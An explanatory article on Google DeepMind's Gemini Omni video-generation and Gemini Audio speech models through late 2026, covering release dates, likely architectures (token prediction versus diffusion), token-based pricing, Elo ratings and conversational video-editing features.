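# Gemini Omni and Gemini Audio: Google DeepMind's video and speech models as of November 2026

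## What did Google DeepMind release, and when?

Gemini Omni and Gemini Audio are two families of AI models from Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. Gemini Omni generates and edits video. A user supplies text, images, existing footage and, in some products, sound, and gets back a short clip, which they can change by typing further instructions. Gemini Audio covers the Gemini models that work with speech. They hold live spoken conversations, transcribe recordings, translate a speaker into another language and read text aloud. "Gemini" on its own means both Google's general-purpose models, which mainly write text, and the chatbot app that runs on them.

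Omni so far has a single line of models, Omni Flash, with three versions in 2026. Gemini Audio is a label for many separate models, each for a particular job, and eleven of them were new in 2026.

On its Omni page, as of 25 November 2026, Google DeepMind invites users to "create anything from any input – starting with video" and compares the model to Nano Banana, Google's image generator, "but for video". On its Gemini Audio page, as of 3 December, it promises "natural and powerful audio models" and sorts them by task, with separate entries for live voice interfaces, speech-to-speech translation, transcription and two grades of speech generation.

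Google had already used the Omni slogan in May, in its launch post *Introducing Gemini Omni*. The slogan is broader than the product, and its "anything" is best read as a plan. At launch, Omni produced only video, and the only sound a user could supply as a reference was a voice. Google wrote that it would support image and audio output "in time", but the late-November page still showed only video output.

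### The Omni releases

Google presented Omni at Google I/O, its yearly developer conference, on 19 May 2026. *Google Releases Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 Flash* (ypyl, 2026), a blog post from that day, covered both launches. Omni Flash was first available in the Gemini app, Flow (Google's filmmaking tool) and YouTube Shorts.

Omni 1.1 Flash followed on 27 August. Nangia and Fortin (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, presented it to developers, who reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send it requests and receive results. Google Cloud's specification, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, lists the model's launch stage as "Preview", which means that outsiders can use it but Google may still change or withdraw it. The next stage is general availability (GA), at which Google supports a model for regular commercial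 use. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists that general-purpose model as GA since 2 September.

Google DeepMind released the third version, Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November. Nangia (2026) announced 15-second clips, better consistency and a lower price in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. The previous limit was 10 seconds (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*).

### The audio releases

Gemini Audio has no comparable launch date. Google was using the name before any of this year's models existed. Xu and Sainath's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, which covers an update to the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, carries a Gemini Audio logo. Google DeepMind also had a Gemini Audio page by April 2026, so the page current in November does not mark a launch.

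Google DeepMind released its first audio model of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on 26 March. The model is for spoken conversation, and Wu and Ding (2026) claimed in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that it had better precision and shorter delays. Developers got it in preview through the Live API, Google's interface for continuous two-way audio and video (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*). Three weeks later, Google DeepMind released a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns writing into spoken audio. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, Meshram and Gubin (2026) introduced the model's "audio tags", which direct how the voice delivers a line.

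Gemini 3.5 Live Translate came out on or before 26 June, because Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that keeps copies of Google's developer documentation, had a preview version on file by then. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe followed on 26 August. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes a public preview in two forms, one for live streams and one for recordings. The model replaced Chirp 3. Android Authority noted that Google had already released Gemini 3.6 and 3.7 by then, so a lower version number does not mean an earlier release. Omni's versions (1.1, 1.2) are numbered separately.

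Google DeepMind launched two conversation models of the 3.8 generation on September 15, 2026 (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*). Google immediately began using them in its own products, including Gmail and the note-taking app Keep (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*). On September 24, it added a moving on-screen figure to the voice (Chang and Zheng, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*).

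Two speech generators, 3.8 Flash TTS and 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, also belong to this generation. They probably launched between 15 and 24 September, though the evidence is indirect. Fortin and Schaeff (2026), in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*, did not include them when naming Google's latest audio models on 15 September. By 24 September they had a model card, a short public document in which a developer describes a model's design, tests, limits and safeguards.

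The September models were Google's newest in audio throughout November, according to *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's dated index of these documents. On 2 December, Li and Crew (2026) announced successors for conversation and translation in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. The new conversation model starts to speak after 0.39 seconds, down from just over a second, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reports that the rollout covers the Gemini app, Search, Translate and Meet, among other places. Transcription and text-to-speech got no Gemini 4 version that day, so the August and September models remain the newest for those two jobs.

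| Date (2026) | Release | What it added | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Faster, more precise spoken conversation | Wu and Ding |
| 15 April | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | Audio tags that direct the delivery of a line | Meshram and Gubin |
| 19 May | Gemini Omni Flash | First Omni model: video from mixed inputs, editing by conversation | Google |
| By 26 June | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Live speech-to-speech translation, in preview | Tech Dev Notes |
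| 26 August | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and Transcribe Live | Cleaned-up transcripts in over 85 languages | Google |
| 27 August | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | New creative controls for developers | Nangia and Fortin |
| 15 September | Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | New generation of conversation models | Ouyang and Jaganathan |
| By 24 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS | Voices made from a written description (Flash TTS only); a lighter model for bulk work | Google DeepMind |
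| 24 September | Live Avatar for Gemini 3.8 Live | A visible speaker in near real time | Chang and Zheng |
| 5 November | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Clips of up to 15 seconds, better consistency | Nangia |
| 2 December | Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate | Quicker replies; translation that starts in under two seconds | TestingCatalog |

The model card index gives the date Google published or last updated each card, which can differ from the model's release date. The card for the original Omni Flash is dated 27 August, three months after the model came out and the same day as the 1.1 release. Version 1.1 has no row of its own, which suggests that Google added it to the existing card.

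### The week of 5 to 10 November

Omni 1.2 Flash is the only model whose card is dated that week. The previous card, for the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon, is dated 13 October. Google released Omni in several products on the same day, including Flow and Google Vids, its video tool for work. Another model from that month, Gemini 4 Neon, appears in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* on 23 November as a new option in CodeMender, a tool that finds and fixes software flaws.

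Model cards cover only models, though, and Google also announces things that don't get one, such as app features and business deals. It is unclear which of those it announced between 5 and 10 November. Neither model family had a second release that week.

### Omni, Audio and Google's other generators

Google has several other systems that make media, and the overlaps confuse people. Nano Banana makes and edits still images, Veo makes video, and Lyria makes music. Genie makes interactive worlds that a user can move through while the model generates them.

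Google's launch post described Omni as the next step after Nano Banana and did not mention Veo. Google DeepMind also lists the model cards for Omni, Nano Banana and the audio models under "Gemini", and those for Veo and Lyria under "Generative models". This grouping is weak evidence about how the models were built, but it fits Google's claim that Omni can draw on Gemini's general knowledge when it makes a video.

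Omni competes most obviously with Veo. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* explained at the launch that Veo 3.1 worked from written prompts and images, while Omni can also edit existing footage on request. Engadget also guessed that Omni was a step up from Veo. That guess seems more plausible now than it did in May, because the newest Veo card, for Veo 3.1 Lite, dates from 8 April, before Omni was released, though Google DeepMind could still release a new Veo.

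Google DeepMind has continued to develop Lyria, its music model, alongside Omni, and published a model card for Lyria 3.5 on 29 July. Omni can add background music, but its output is a video clip. Gemini Audio is limited to speech, though it can be used with Lyria. AI Engineer's notes on a conference talk from April 2026 describe a demonstration that combined live conversation with music generation.

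Genie differs most from Omni because a Genie world has to respond to whatever its user does next, while an Omni clip is fixed once the model has made it. The blogger ypyl listed "virtual worlds" among the things the Omni family works with, but Google's launch post named only images and audio as future outputs.

The general-purpose Gemini models accept far more types of media than they produce. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes audio and video as input, but Google's developer page *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists audio generation, image generation and the Live API as "not supported". A developer who wants a spoken answer or a video has to call a model from another family.

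### Tokens, transformers and "natively multimodal"

All these models split their material into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, a thin slice of the recording in audio, and a small patch of the picture in an image. Google also bills by the token. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google Cloud equates about 8.4 hours of audio with one million tokens, or roughly 33 tokens a second and 2,000 a minute. A transcript of a minute of talk would need perhaps 200 tokens, but it would leave out information that the audio carries, such as tone, hesitation and background noise.

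A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large models of this kind. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the whole sequence through many layers. In each layer, every token's numbers change according to a weighted mix of other tokens' numbers, and the network calculates new weights for every input. This step, called attention, allows the word "bank" to mean a riverside in one sentence and a lender in another. The tokens don't have to come from text, so the same design can handle sound and pictures.

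Google calls Gemini "natively multimodal" in the Omni launch post. A modality is a kind of data, such as text or sound. The older way to build a voice assistant was to chain three programs, one to turn speech into text, one to write a reply, and one to read the reply aloud. The second program received only text, so it could not use tone of voice to tell a sarcastic "great" from a sincere one. Developers of a natively multimodal model instead train one network on several kinds of data together, so that it can learn the links between them. The phrase refers to how Google trained a model, so a given Gemini model may not produce every kind of output, as the restrictions on Gemini 3.8 Flash show.

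### Elo ratings

Nobody has a ruler for the quality of a video or a voice, so testers often fall back on votes. A person sees or hears two results for the same request, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. An Elo rating, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, condenses thousands of such votes into one number per model. If model A stands D points above model B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

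P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If models A and B have equal ratings, A is expected to win 50% of the votes between them. A's expected share rises to 53% with a lead of 20 points, 57% with 50, 64% with 100, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. Every 400 points multiplies A's odds of winning by ten. The formula can also convert a share of votes into a lead, so a model that wins 55% of its votes against another should be rated about 35 points higher.

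In the classic version, the ratings change after each vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser loses the same number, where P is the chance of winning that the formula gave the winner beforehand and K is a constant that sets the step size. With K at 32, a model that leads by 200 points gains about 8 if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses. Many leaderboards now use the same formula but fit all the votes at once.

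Only the differences between scores on the same leaderboard are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1,300 on one site can't be compared with 1,250 on another. Small differences may also be due to chance. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, and it takes several thousand votes to distinguish that from an even split. The scores also measure voters' preferences rather than accuracy, and voters who like the look of a marble run video may not notice that the marble speeds up as it rolls uphill.

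## How does Gemini Omni turn text, images and video into a new clip?

Google has disclosed Omni's network type and, roughly, its training data, but not how it produces a picture. Most of the detail comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), released in May with the first version. Omni Flash is a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs, and it returns video with sound.

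Google trained Gemini Omni on audio, video, images and text. The audio and video had written captions at different levels of detail, so one clip might have had both "a dog runs along a beach" and a full paragraph about the dog, the light and the camera movement. Software wrote some of these captions. A model learns from captions which words go with which sights and sounds, and a mix of short and long ones should help it with both short and long prompts. Google also filtered the training videos for compliance, safety and quality, and deduplicated them semantically, which normally means removing clips with nearly the same content even when the files differ, such as a cropped copy of another video. A model trained on the same clip many times is more likely to memorise it.

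The training ran on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for neural networks. It used JAX, Google's library for heavy numerical work, and ML Pathways, which spreads one job over many chips.

The card does not give the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the amount of data, the number of chips or the length of the training run. It doesn't name the data's sources, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Google used YouTube videos. It also doesn't name the generation method, which can't be inferred from the word "transformer" because both of the main published methods can use one. The card describes only the first version. Google DeepMind updated it in August and published a separate card for 1.2 Flash in November, and the model's design may have changed between versions.

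### Compressing the video

Both methods usually start by making the video smaller. Google's developer reference page, *Gemini Omni Flash*, gives Omni's frame rate as 24 frames a second. At 720p, each frame has 1,280 × 720 pixels with three colour values each, so one second of video contains about 66 million numbers. Attention compares tokens with one another, so treating each number as a token would take far too much computation.

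Developers therefore train a compressor first. It has an encoder, which turns video into a much smaller block of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns the latent back into video. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction look like the original. A common setting in open video models shrinks the width and height by a factor of eight and the time by a factor of four, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position. That leaves about 1.4 million numbers a second, 48 times fewer than in the uncompressed video. If the transformer then treats each 2 × 2 block of positions as one token, it processes 21,600 tokens for each second of 720p video.

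Encoders also process the user's photographs and clips, so the transformer can receive the written prompt, a picture of a character and a video clip as one sequence. It can then use attention to link the phrase "the woman in the red coat" to the right part of the picture. It is not known whether Omni's compressor resembles the common one.

### Method one: predicting tokens in sequence

The first method treats video the way a language model treats text. The compressor has to produce discrete tokens, so it rounds each piece of the latent to the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. Each piece is then represented by its entry's number, such as 18,204, much as each word in a language model's vocabulary has a number.

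During training, the transformer sees the user's material, c, and the video tokens up to some point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training objective is to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −[log p(x₁ | c) + log p(x₂ | x₁, c) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N−1, c)]

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the real clip. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 25%, that token adds 1.39 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% it adds nothing.

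To make a new clip, the model draws one token from its probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the clip is complete. The decoder then turns the tokens into frames. Developers can often adjust the draw with two settings. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and top_p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total.

Google has built such a model before. *VideoPoet* (Kondratyuk, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a language-model-style transformer on tokens for text, images, video and sound. *Emu3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which is not a Google model, used only next-token prediction for text, images and video. Its compressor turned four frames of 512 × 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens from a codebook of 32,768 entries.

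This approach uses one training objective for everything and lets developers reuse most of what they know about training language models. But generation is slow because, at 21,600 tokens per second of video, a ten-second clip would take 216,000 draws, each dependent on the ones before. An early mistake stays in the sequence and affects what follows. Rounding to a codebook also discards fine detail, and viewers notice the loss in faces and small lettering.

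### Method two: diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion produces the whole clip at once, starting from random noise. It doesn't need a codebook because the network works directly on the latent's continuous numbers.

For training, the developer takes the latent of a real clip, x₀, and a block of random noise of the same size, ε. A number t between 0 and 1 sets how much noise goes into the mix. In the simplest form of flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, the mixture is

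x_t = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

The network sees x_t, t and the user's material c, and has to predict the direction from the clean clip to the noise, which is ε − x₀. Its loss is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖²

where v is the network's prediction. In the older diffusion recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the network predicts the noise ε itself, and the mixing formula is a little different.

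An example with a single number shows how this recovers a clean clip. Suppose the clean value is 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.75. The mixture is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.25, and the correct direction is −1 − 2 = −3. Subtracting 0.75 times that direction from the mixture gives −0.25 − 0.75 × (−3) = 2, the clean value.

A trained network can't turn the noisy block into a clip in one step, because many different clips could match the same block. Its best prediction is an average of them all, which is blurry. So the software takes a small step, uses the network to predict a new direction and steps again, often a few dozen times. The first steps tend to set the layout and large movements, and the later ones fill in texture. Every step processes the whole clip, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but the chips can work on all positions in parallel.

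Since every frame changes at every step, a later frame can influence an earlier one. Sound can go through the same process. Google's technical report on Veo 3 (2025) describes "latent diffusion" applied jointly to the compressed video and audio, which helps the sound of a door slamming match the moment it closes.

### Combining the two

A model that has to follow a conversation and also paint convincing frames could use both methods. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed how to do so within one network in *Transfusion*. Their transformer predicted text one token at a time and produced images by diffusion, and they trained it on the sum of the two losses:

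L = L_text + λ × L_diffusion

Transfusion balanced the two tasks with a weight λ, set to 5. A text token could attend only to what came before it, while the patches of an image could all attend to one another. In image generation, Transfusion did better than a comparable model that turned images into discrete tokens, while using less than a third as much compute.

Xie, Yang and Shou (2025) extended the idea to video in *Show-o2*. They gave a language model one output part that predicts words and another that performs flow matching on compressed images and video. In *UniVideo*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the video generator separate from the language model. A multimodal language model interpreted the instruction and reference material, then passed its internal results to a diffusion transformer that made the video. They had not trained the system on free-form video editing, but it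 could change an object's material in a clip by applying what it had learned from image-editing examples.

UniVideo is a useful comparison because it does a similar task to Omni. It also shows why "native" is an imprecise term, since a company could describe any of these systems as a multimodal transformer that turns mixed inputs into video.

### Which method does Omni use?

Google DeepMind has not said publicly which method Omni uses to generate video. The best clue is the model card, which says Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". Veo, Google's main video model before Omni, uses latent diffusion, so Omni probably has a diffusion or flow-matching component too. But the line is a product description, and "combines" could mean anything from a shared network to a shared set of training videos.

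There is better evidence that some part of the system writes text before the video appears. In Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, a developer guide for version 1.1, the raw response to a request contains the user's input, then a "thought", then the finished video. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* also lists a separate price for Omni's text output, labelled "response and reasoning". Google says that Omni by default splits a clip into several shots, tries to build a story from the prompt and adds a fitting soundtrack, which a planning step would help explain. It isn't clear from these documents whether any planning happens in the same network that generates the video.

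The settings available to developers are a weaker clue. Google Cloud lists temperature and top_p, which control token-by-token prediction, for Omni 1.1 Flash, with defaults of 1.0 and 0.95, but Google's guide to the same version lists both as unsupported. Even if they work on Google Cloud, they may affect only the text. According to the guide, the model also has no separate field for negative prompts (descriptions of what to avoid), which many diffusion systems offer. Users can instead put instructions such as "no dialogue" in the ordinary prompt.

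Omni's handling of longer videos fits diffusion slightly better than token prediction. When it extends a clip, it uses the last ten seconds as context and changes some of the final frames to smooth the join. A diffusion model can easily regenerate overlapping frames, while a plain token predictor would continue from the existing frames without changing them. But if a compressor packs several frames together, either kind of model could have to redo the last few. Omni can also fill in the movement between a given first frame and last frame. This suits a method that works on the whole clip at once, but a token predictor can do it too if its input includes the last frame.

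Gemini Omni most likely joins a Gemini-type language model to a diffusion or flow-matching generator. This design fits Google's description, its history with Veo and the direction of published research. Omni could instead be a pure token predictor, as Google's billing in tokens might seem to suggest.

### What the token counts reveal

The first version available to developers came out on 30 June. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists maximums of 57,920 output tokens and ten seconds per clip. Dividing the tokens by the seconds gives 5,792 tokens per second of video, or about 241 per frame at 24 frames per second.

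Google confirms the rate on its August price page for developers, which gives 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video and a price of $17.50 per million. The cost of a second is therefore

5,792 × $17.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.101

which matches the advertised price of about 10 cents. A ten-second clip came to $1.01. Version 1.2 keeps the token rate but costs less per token, so a second is now about 7 cents.

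Google has not explained the rate of 5,792 tokens per second, but it may have started out as 240 tokens for each of 24 frames, plus 32 for sound. Google Cloud counts a second of input audio as 32 tokens, and subtracting those leaves 5,760, which is exactly 24 × 240. This gives some support to reading 5,792 as the number of tokens Omni actually generates each second.

The rates for other resolutions fit that reading badly. This table compares Google Cloud's token rates with the number of pixels in each format.

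| Output | Pixels per frame, relative to 720p | Billing tokens per second | Tokens, relative to 720p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 360p | 0.25 | 1,931 | 0.33 |
| 720p | 1 | 5,792 | 1 |
| 1080p | 2.25 | 8,688 | 1.5 |
| 4K | 9 | 17,376 | 3 |

According to Google's developer guide, Omni's 1080p and 4K videos are upscaled, meaning that software enlarges a finished video and fills in plausible detail. This is why 4K video is billed at only three times as many tokens as 720p video, even though each frame has nine times as many pixels. Video at 720p is billed at 5,792 tokens a second. Upscaling to 1080p adds 2,896 tokens a second, for a total of 8,688, and upscaling to 4K adds 11,584, for a total of 17,376. These charges are exactly half and exactly double the 720p rate, so they look more like set prices than counts of anything inside the network.

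The output limits are further evidence. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, a listing by the software directory TrustList (2026) that draws on Google's developer pages, gives version 1.2's maximum output as 65,536 tokens, as does ModelIndex.ai's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). At the billing rate of 5,792 tokens a second, that limit would allow only 11.3 seconds of video, but the model makes 15-second clips, which Google bills as 86,880 tokens. If the listed limit is right, it must count something other than billing tokens.

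Tokens are not a fixed measure of work across Google's models either. The optional animated avatar for Gemini 3.8 Live uses 6,192 billing tokens a second, slightly more than Omni's 720p video, but Google charges about an eleventh as much for it. Token counts are useful for predicting a bill, but they are very weak evidence about Omni's design, because a company can just as easily bill for a diffusion model in tokens.

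### Does "anything from any input" hold?

For version 1.2, the slogan overstates what the model can output, and its claim about inputs is hard to verify. Its accuracy also depends on where a person uses the model. In the table, "audio file" means a separate recording, not a video's soundtrack.

| Where people use 1.2 Flash | Text, images and video as input | Audio file as input | Output | Source |
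| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini API | Yes, with video up to 15 seconds | Not listed | Video with sound, and text | TrustList, ModelIndex.ai |
| Google Cloud | Yes, according to the price list | On the price list, but this does not prove that uploads work | Video with sound, and text | Google Cloud |
| Gemini app, Flow and Google Vids | Advertised for Omni in general | Advertised for Omni in general | Video with sound | Google DeepMind |

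Support for audio input is less certain than support for text, images and video. Google DeepMind promises on its Omni page to turn "any reference—image, text, video, or audio" into one result, but it doesn't specify which products accept a recording, and it notes that features vary by subscription and region. PhoneArena's *Google's newest AI model lets you edit video* (2026) also listed audio among the accepted references at the launch in May, although Google's launch post said that only voices were available at that point.

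Developers got versions without audio input. Google Cloud's specifications for the June version and for 1.1 Flash both list audio as "not supported". The Gemini API guide for 1.1 also excludes audio references, and adds that the model ignores the sound in any reference video. DeepLearning.AI's *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* described the June version as taking text, images and video and producing 720p video with synchronised sound.

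Google Cloud's price list includes audio among the inputs for all three versions, but the specifications for two of them exclude audio, so the list doesn't establish whether 1.2 accepts it. In a Google Cloud post, Elav Horwitz of the advertising group WPP praised Omni Flash for accepting "image, audio, and video input references". This isn't conclusive either, because WPP had early access and may have used features that other customers did not get.

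The most likely explanation is that the network can process sound but Google limits what people may upload. The model card lists audio files as an input, and one of Google DeepMind's example prompts makes the lights in a block of flats switch on in time with the music. Google is also holding back Omni's ability to change what people say in a video, and letting people upload any audio would raise similar concerns.

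A ModelIndex.ai listing updated on 6 November gives text and video as the only outputs of version 1.2. In May, Google had promised separate images and audio too. Omni seems able to make still images, since the May card included "image generation" among the capabilities that Google planned to evaluate. Developers receive the text alongside the video, and Google Cloud describes it as a "response".

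## How do users edit and control a video?

Users edit an Omni video by typing the change they want, and they get back a new version of the clip. Google calls this conversational editing. In the Gemini app, it works like an ordinary chat. Developers use the Interactions API, Google's interface for multi-turn exchanges with a model.

### One turn of editing

Google's developer guide for 1.1 Flash starts with a request that contains the model's name and the prompt "A woman playing violin outdoors." Google's servers run the model, store the exchange and return a video with an ID. To change the video, the developer sends that ID with a new instruction, "Make the violin invisible." The developer doesn't need to upload the first video again because Google still has it. The response is another complete video with its own ID, which the developer can use for the next edit.

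Google stores these exchanges by default. It keeps them for 55 days on paid plans and one day on the free tier, according to Remote OpenClaw's *Gemini Interactions API Skill*, a copy of Google's notes for coding agents. Developers can turn storage off to get faster results, but then they can't edit the video by its ID.

According to Google's *Interactions API*, developers must resend generation settings with every turn, or the settings return to their defaults. For Omni, those settings include an optional label that specifies whether the model should edit a clip, extend it or use it as a reference. Google recommends using the label only if the prompt alone fails, because the label adds constraints.

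In an edit, the earlier video is part of the input, so the model can reproduce the woman's face, coat and surroundings. If the developer had instead requested a new clip of "a woman miming the violin outdoors", the model would have had only those words to work from, and the clip would probably have shown a different person somewhere else. Vercel, a hosting company that sells access to both Omni and Veo, draws the same contrast between them, since Veo makes one clip per request.

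Each edit produces a whole new video. Google's guide does not mention any way to lock part of the picture, as a mask does in ordinary editing software, so the user relies on the model to reproduce everything that should stay the same. The guide warns that long descriptions can cause unintended changes and suggests adding "Keep everything else the same" to the prompt. For a video of a man on a sofa, it replaces a detailed description of a small black cat running in from the right with a shorter prompt, "Add a cat that jumps onto his lap, he begins to pet it."

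### The violinist, turn by turn

Google's best-known demonstration applies three edits to a video of a violinist. Google DeepMind shows the prompts in order on its Omni page.

The first is "Transport the violinist to the image environment", and it comes with a picture of the new setting. The player's face, clothes, instrument and movements have to stay the same while the background changes. The light on the player should change too, or they will look pasted in.

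The second prompt is "Make the violin invisible". The model now has to preserve the new setting as well as the player. It has to keep the hands moving as if they held an instrument, and invent whatever the violin was covering, such as part of the player's neck and shoulder. The prompt doesn't specify what happens to the bow.

The third edit is "Change the camera angle to be over the violinist's shoulder." It is probably the hardest, since almost every pixel has to change. The player, place and performance must stay the same, and the violin must stay missing, but the model has to show the scene from an angle the previous clip may never have shown. If the picture of the setting showed only one end of a room, the model must make up the other end.

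Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, described the result as "Zero drift" and wrote that even the angle of the player's wrist stayed identical in the new setting. This is weak evidence of how Omni usually performs, because Google chose the example, Atlas Cloud was promoting a product, and the view from behind the shoulder hides much of the player's face, which viewers would otherwise compare.

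The demonstration also stops at three edits, the limit Google gave developers in June. *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* said users could "stack up to three sequential edits". The guide for 1.1 gives no maximum.

### Image, video and voice references

A reference is material that guides the new video. A user might supply a photo of a cat and another of a ball of yarn, then ask for a video of the cat playing with the yarn. References can also set a style or a movement. In one of Google's examples, a drawing shows how a fish should jump out of the water, and the prompt includes an instruction to leave the drawing out of the finished video.

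The same picture can play several roles, and the model infers which one the user means. Developers can specify the role with short tags that mark each file as a first frame, a last frame or a numbered reference. One of Google's sample prompts uses six numbered images, showing three people and the item each one holds, and assigns each person and their item to a few seconds of the clip. Artlist (2026), a media company that offers Omni to its customers, began requiring them to choose a role in August because requests to edit a video and to use it as a reference "could behave unpredictably".

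The June version accepted reference videos of up to three seconds, but Google admitted that the model did not process them correctly. Version 1.1 let developers supply three clips of up to three seconds each. Nangia and Fortin demonstrated this with three videos of dancers, pictures of a dog, an octopus and a bear, and a picture of a large open space. Their prompt told the model to give each animal one of the dances and put all three animals in the same shot.

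The developer guide describes a narrower capability than that demonstration suggests. It says that video references work best for likenesses, meaning how a person or object looks, and that "reasoning across multiple videos is not supported". The demonstration is compatible with this limit if each clip supplies a separate element. A request that depends on comparing clips, such as "use the better of these two dances", is unsupported.

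Google's image limits differ by product. Google Cloud allows ten images per prompt for version 1.1, while the Gemini API guide states no maximum. For version 1.2, TrustList gives a limit of six reference images, based on Google's developer pages. Pletor, another company that offers the model, lists ten images and three videos of up to 15 seconds each in its documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash*. The 15-second figure is doubtful because Google DeepMind's page still gave three seconds for video references on 25 November, almost three weeks after 1.2 came out. Pletor may have also applied the 15-second limit for videos being edited to reference videos. It is safest to plan for six images and three clips of three seconds each.

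Voice references are the most restricted, because developers using 1.1 could not upload audio. They could only describe the sound they wanted, such as calm background music or "a low tinny radio broadcast".

### First and last frames

Version 1.1 also let developers set the first and last frames of a shot by supplying two pictures and describing how the video should get from one to the other. In one Google example, the clip starts on a drummer in a beige suit, then the camera whips sideways and ends on a saxophonist and a ballet dancer.

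A start or end frame constrains a video more than a reference image does, because the frame itself is supposed to appear in the video. Setting the end frame also limits how much a character or room can change, since the video has to finish on that image. The frames don't determine what happens between them, so a user who cares about that has to describe it. Using the same picture for both frames makes a clip that loops.

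Users can set a first frame alone, but a last frame only works together with a first. Transitions between the two frames did not get longer in November. According to TrustList, they run 3 to 10 seconds in version 1.2, while other new clips can run up to 15.

### Extending a scene

Scene extension continues a video from its end. Each extension adds 3 to 10 seconds, and the user can describe what happens next or write "Continue the scene." Omni 1.1 could not add footage before the start or in the middle.

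According to Nangia and Fortin, earlier models used only the final second of the existing video, while 1.1 can use up to ten seconds. The extra footage matters most for things that are out of sight at the end. If a woman turns her back four seconds before the clip stops, the final second shows only her hair and coat, so an earlier model would have to invent her face when she turns round again. 1.1 can use her face from earlier in the clip.

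Movement and sound also benefit from the extra seconds. If a swing takes three seconds to go back and forth, one second shows a third of that motion, which isn't enough to show how far the swing travels. Music at 120 beats a minute has two beats in one second and twenty in ten, enough for five bars in common time. One second of speech contains perhaps two or three words, which gives the model very little to work from when continuing a voice.

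In 1.1, a user could reach 40 seconds by making a 10-second clip and extending it three times by 10 seconds each. Each extension still used only the latest 10 seconds, so the last one drew on seconds 20 to 30. That footage would not show a character who left at second 18. To bring the character back with the same face, the user could attach a reference image, which Google's guide recommends for keeping extensions accurate.

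When Omni extends a video, it reworks the final frames of the original. Times in the prompt count from the start of the new part, so "after 2s" in an extension of a 10-second clip means second 12. Users can add dialogue when they extend a video that Omni made, but not when they extend an uploaded video in which someone is talking. Uploaded videos could last at most 10 seconds. In late October, Google still did not allow users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom to edit or extend uploaded videos.

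Sources disagree about the maximum length. Google's guide and Nangia and Fortin both give 40 seconds for version 1.1, which settles the matter for that version. Runware, which resells the model, gives a total of 30 seconds in its guide, *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1*. Although it calls this a total, it may have counted only the footage added by three 10-second extensions. TrustList also gives a total of 30 seconds for version 1.2, which could be the same mistake, or Google could have lowered the limit. Any reduction would also affect software built for 1.1, because TrustList reports that requests for 1.1 will go to 1.2 automatically from 3 December. Until Google clarifies the limit, 30 seconds is the safer assumption for developers.

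### Drafts and upscaling

Omni makes 720p video by default. Since version 1.1, users have also been able to request a 360p draft at a third of the cost. Nangia and Fortin advertise drafts as "up to 60% faster". Their footnote bases this on system throughput, so it most likely means that Google's servers can finish up to 1.6 times as many drafts in the same time. A user's wait also depends on the clip's length and how busy the servers are.

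Drafts are useful because people often make several videos before they get one they like. One of Google's sample apps generates three or four 360p versions of an idea, changing one thing at a time, and shows them side by side. Repeating the chosen prompt at 720p may produce a different video, so it is safer to keep the draft and increase its resolution. Pletor describes a "dedicated upscaler" for 1.2 that turns 360p or 720p clips into 1080p or 4K.

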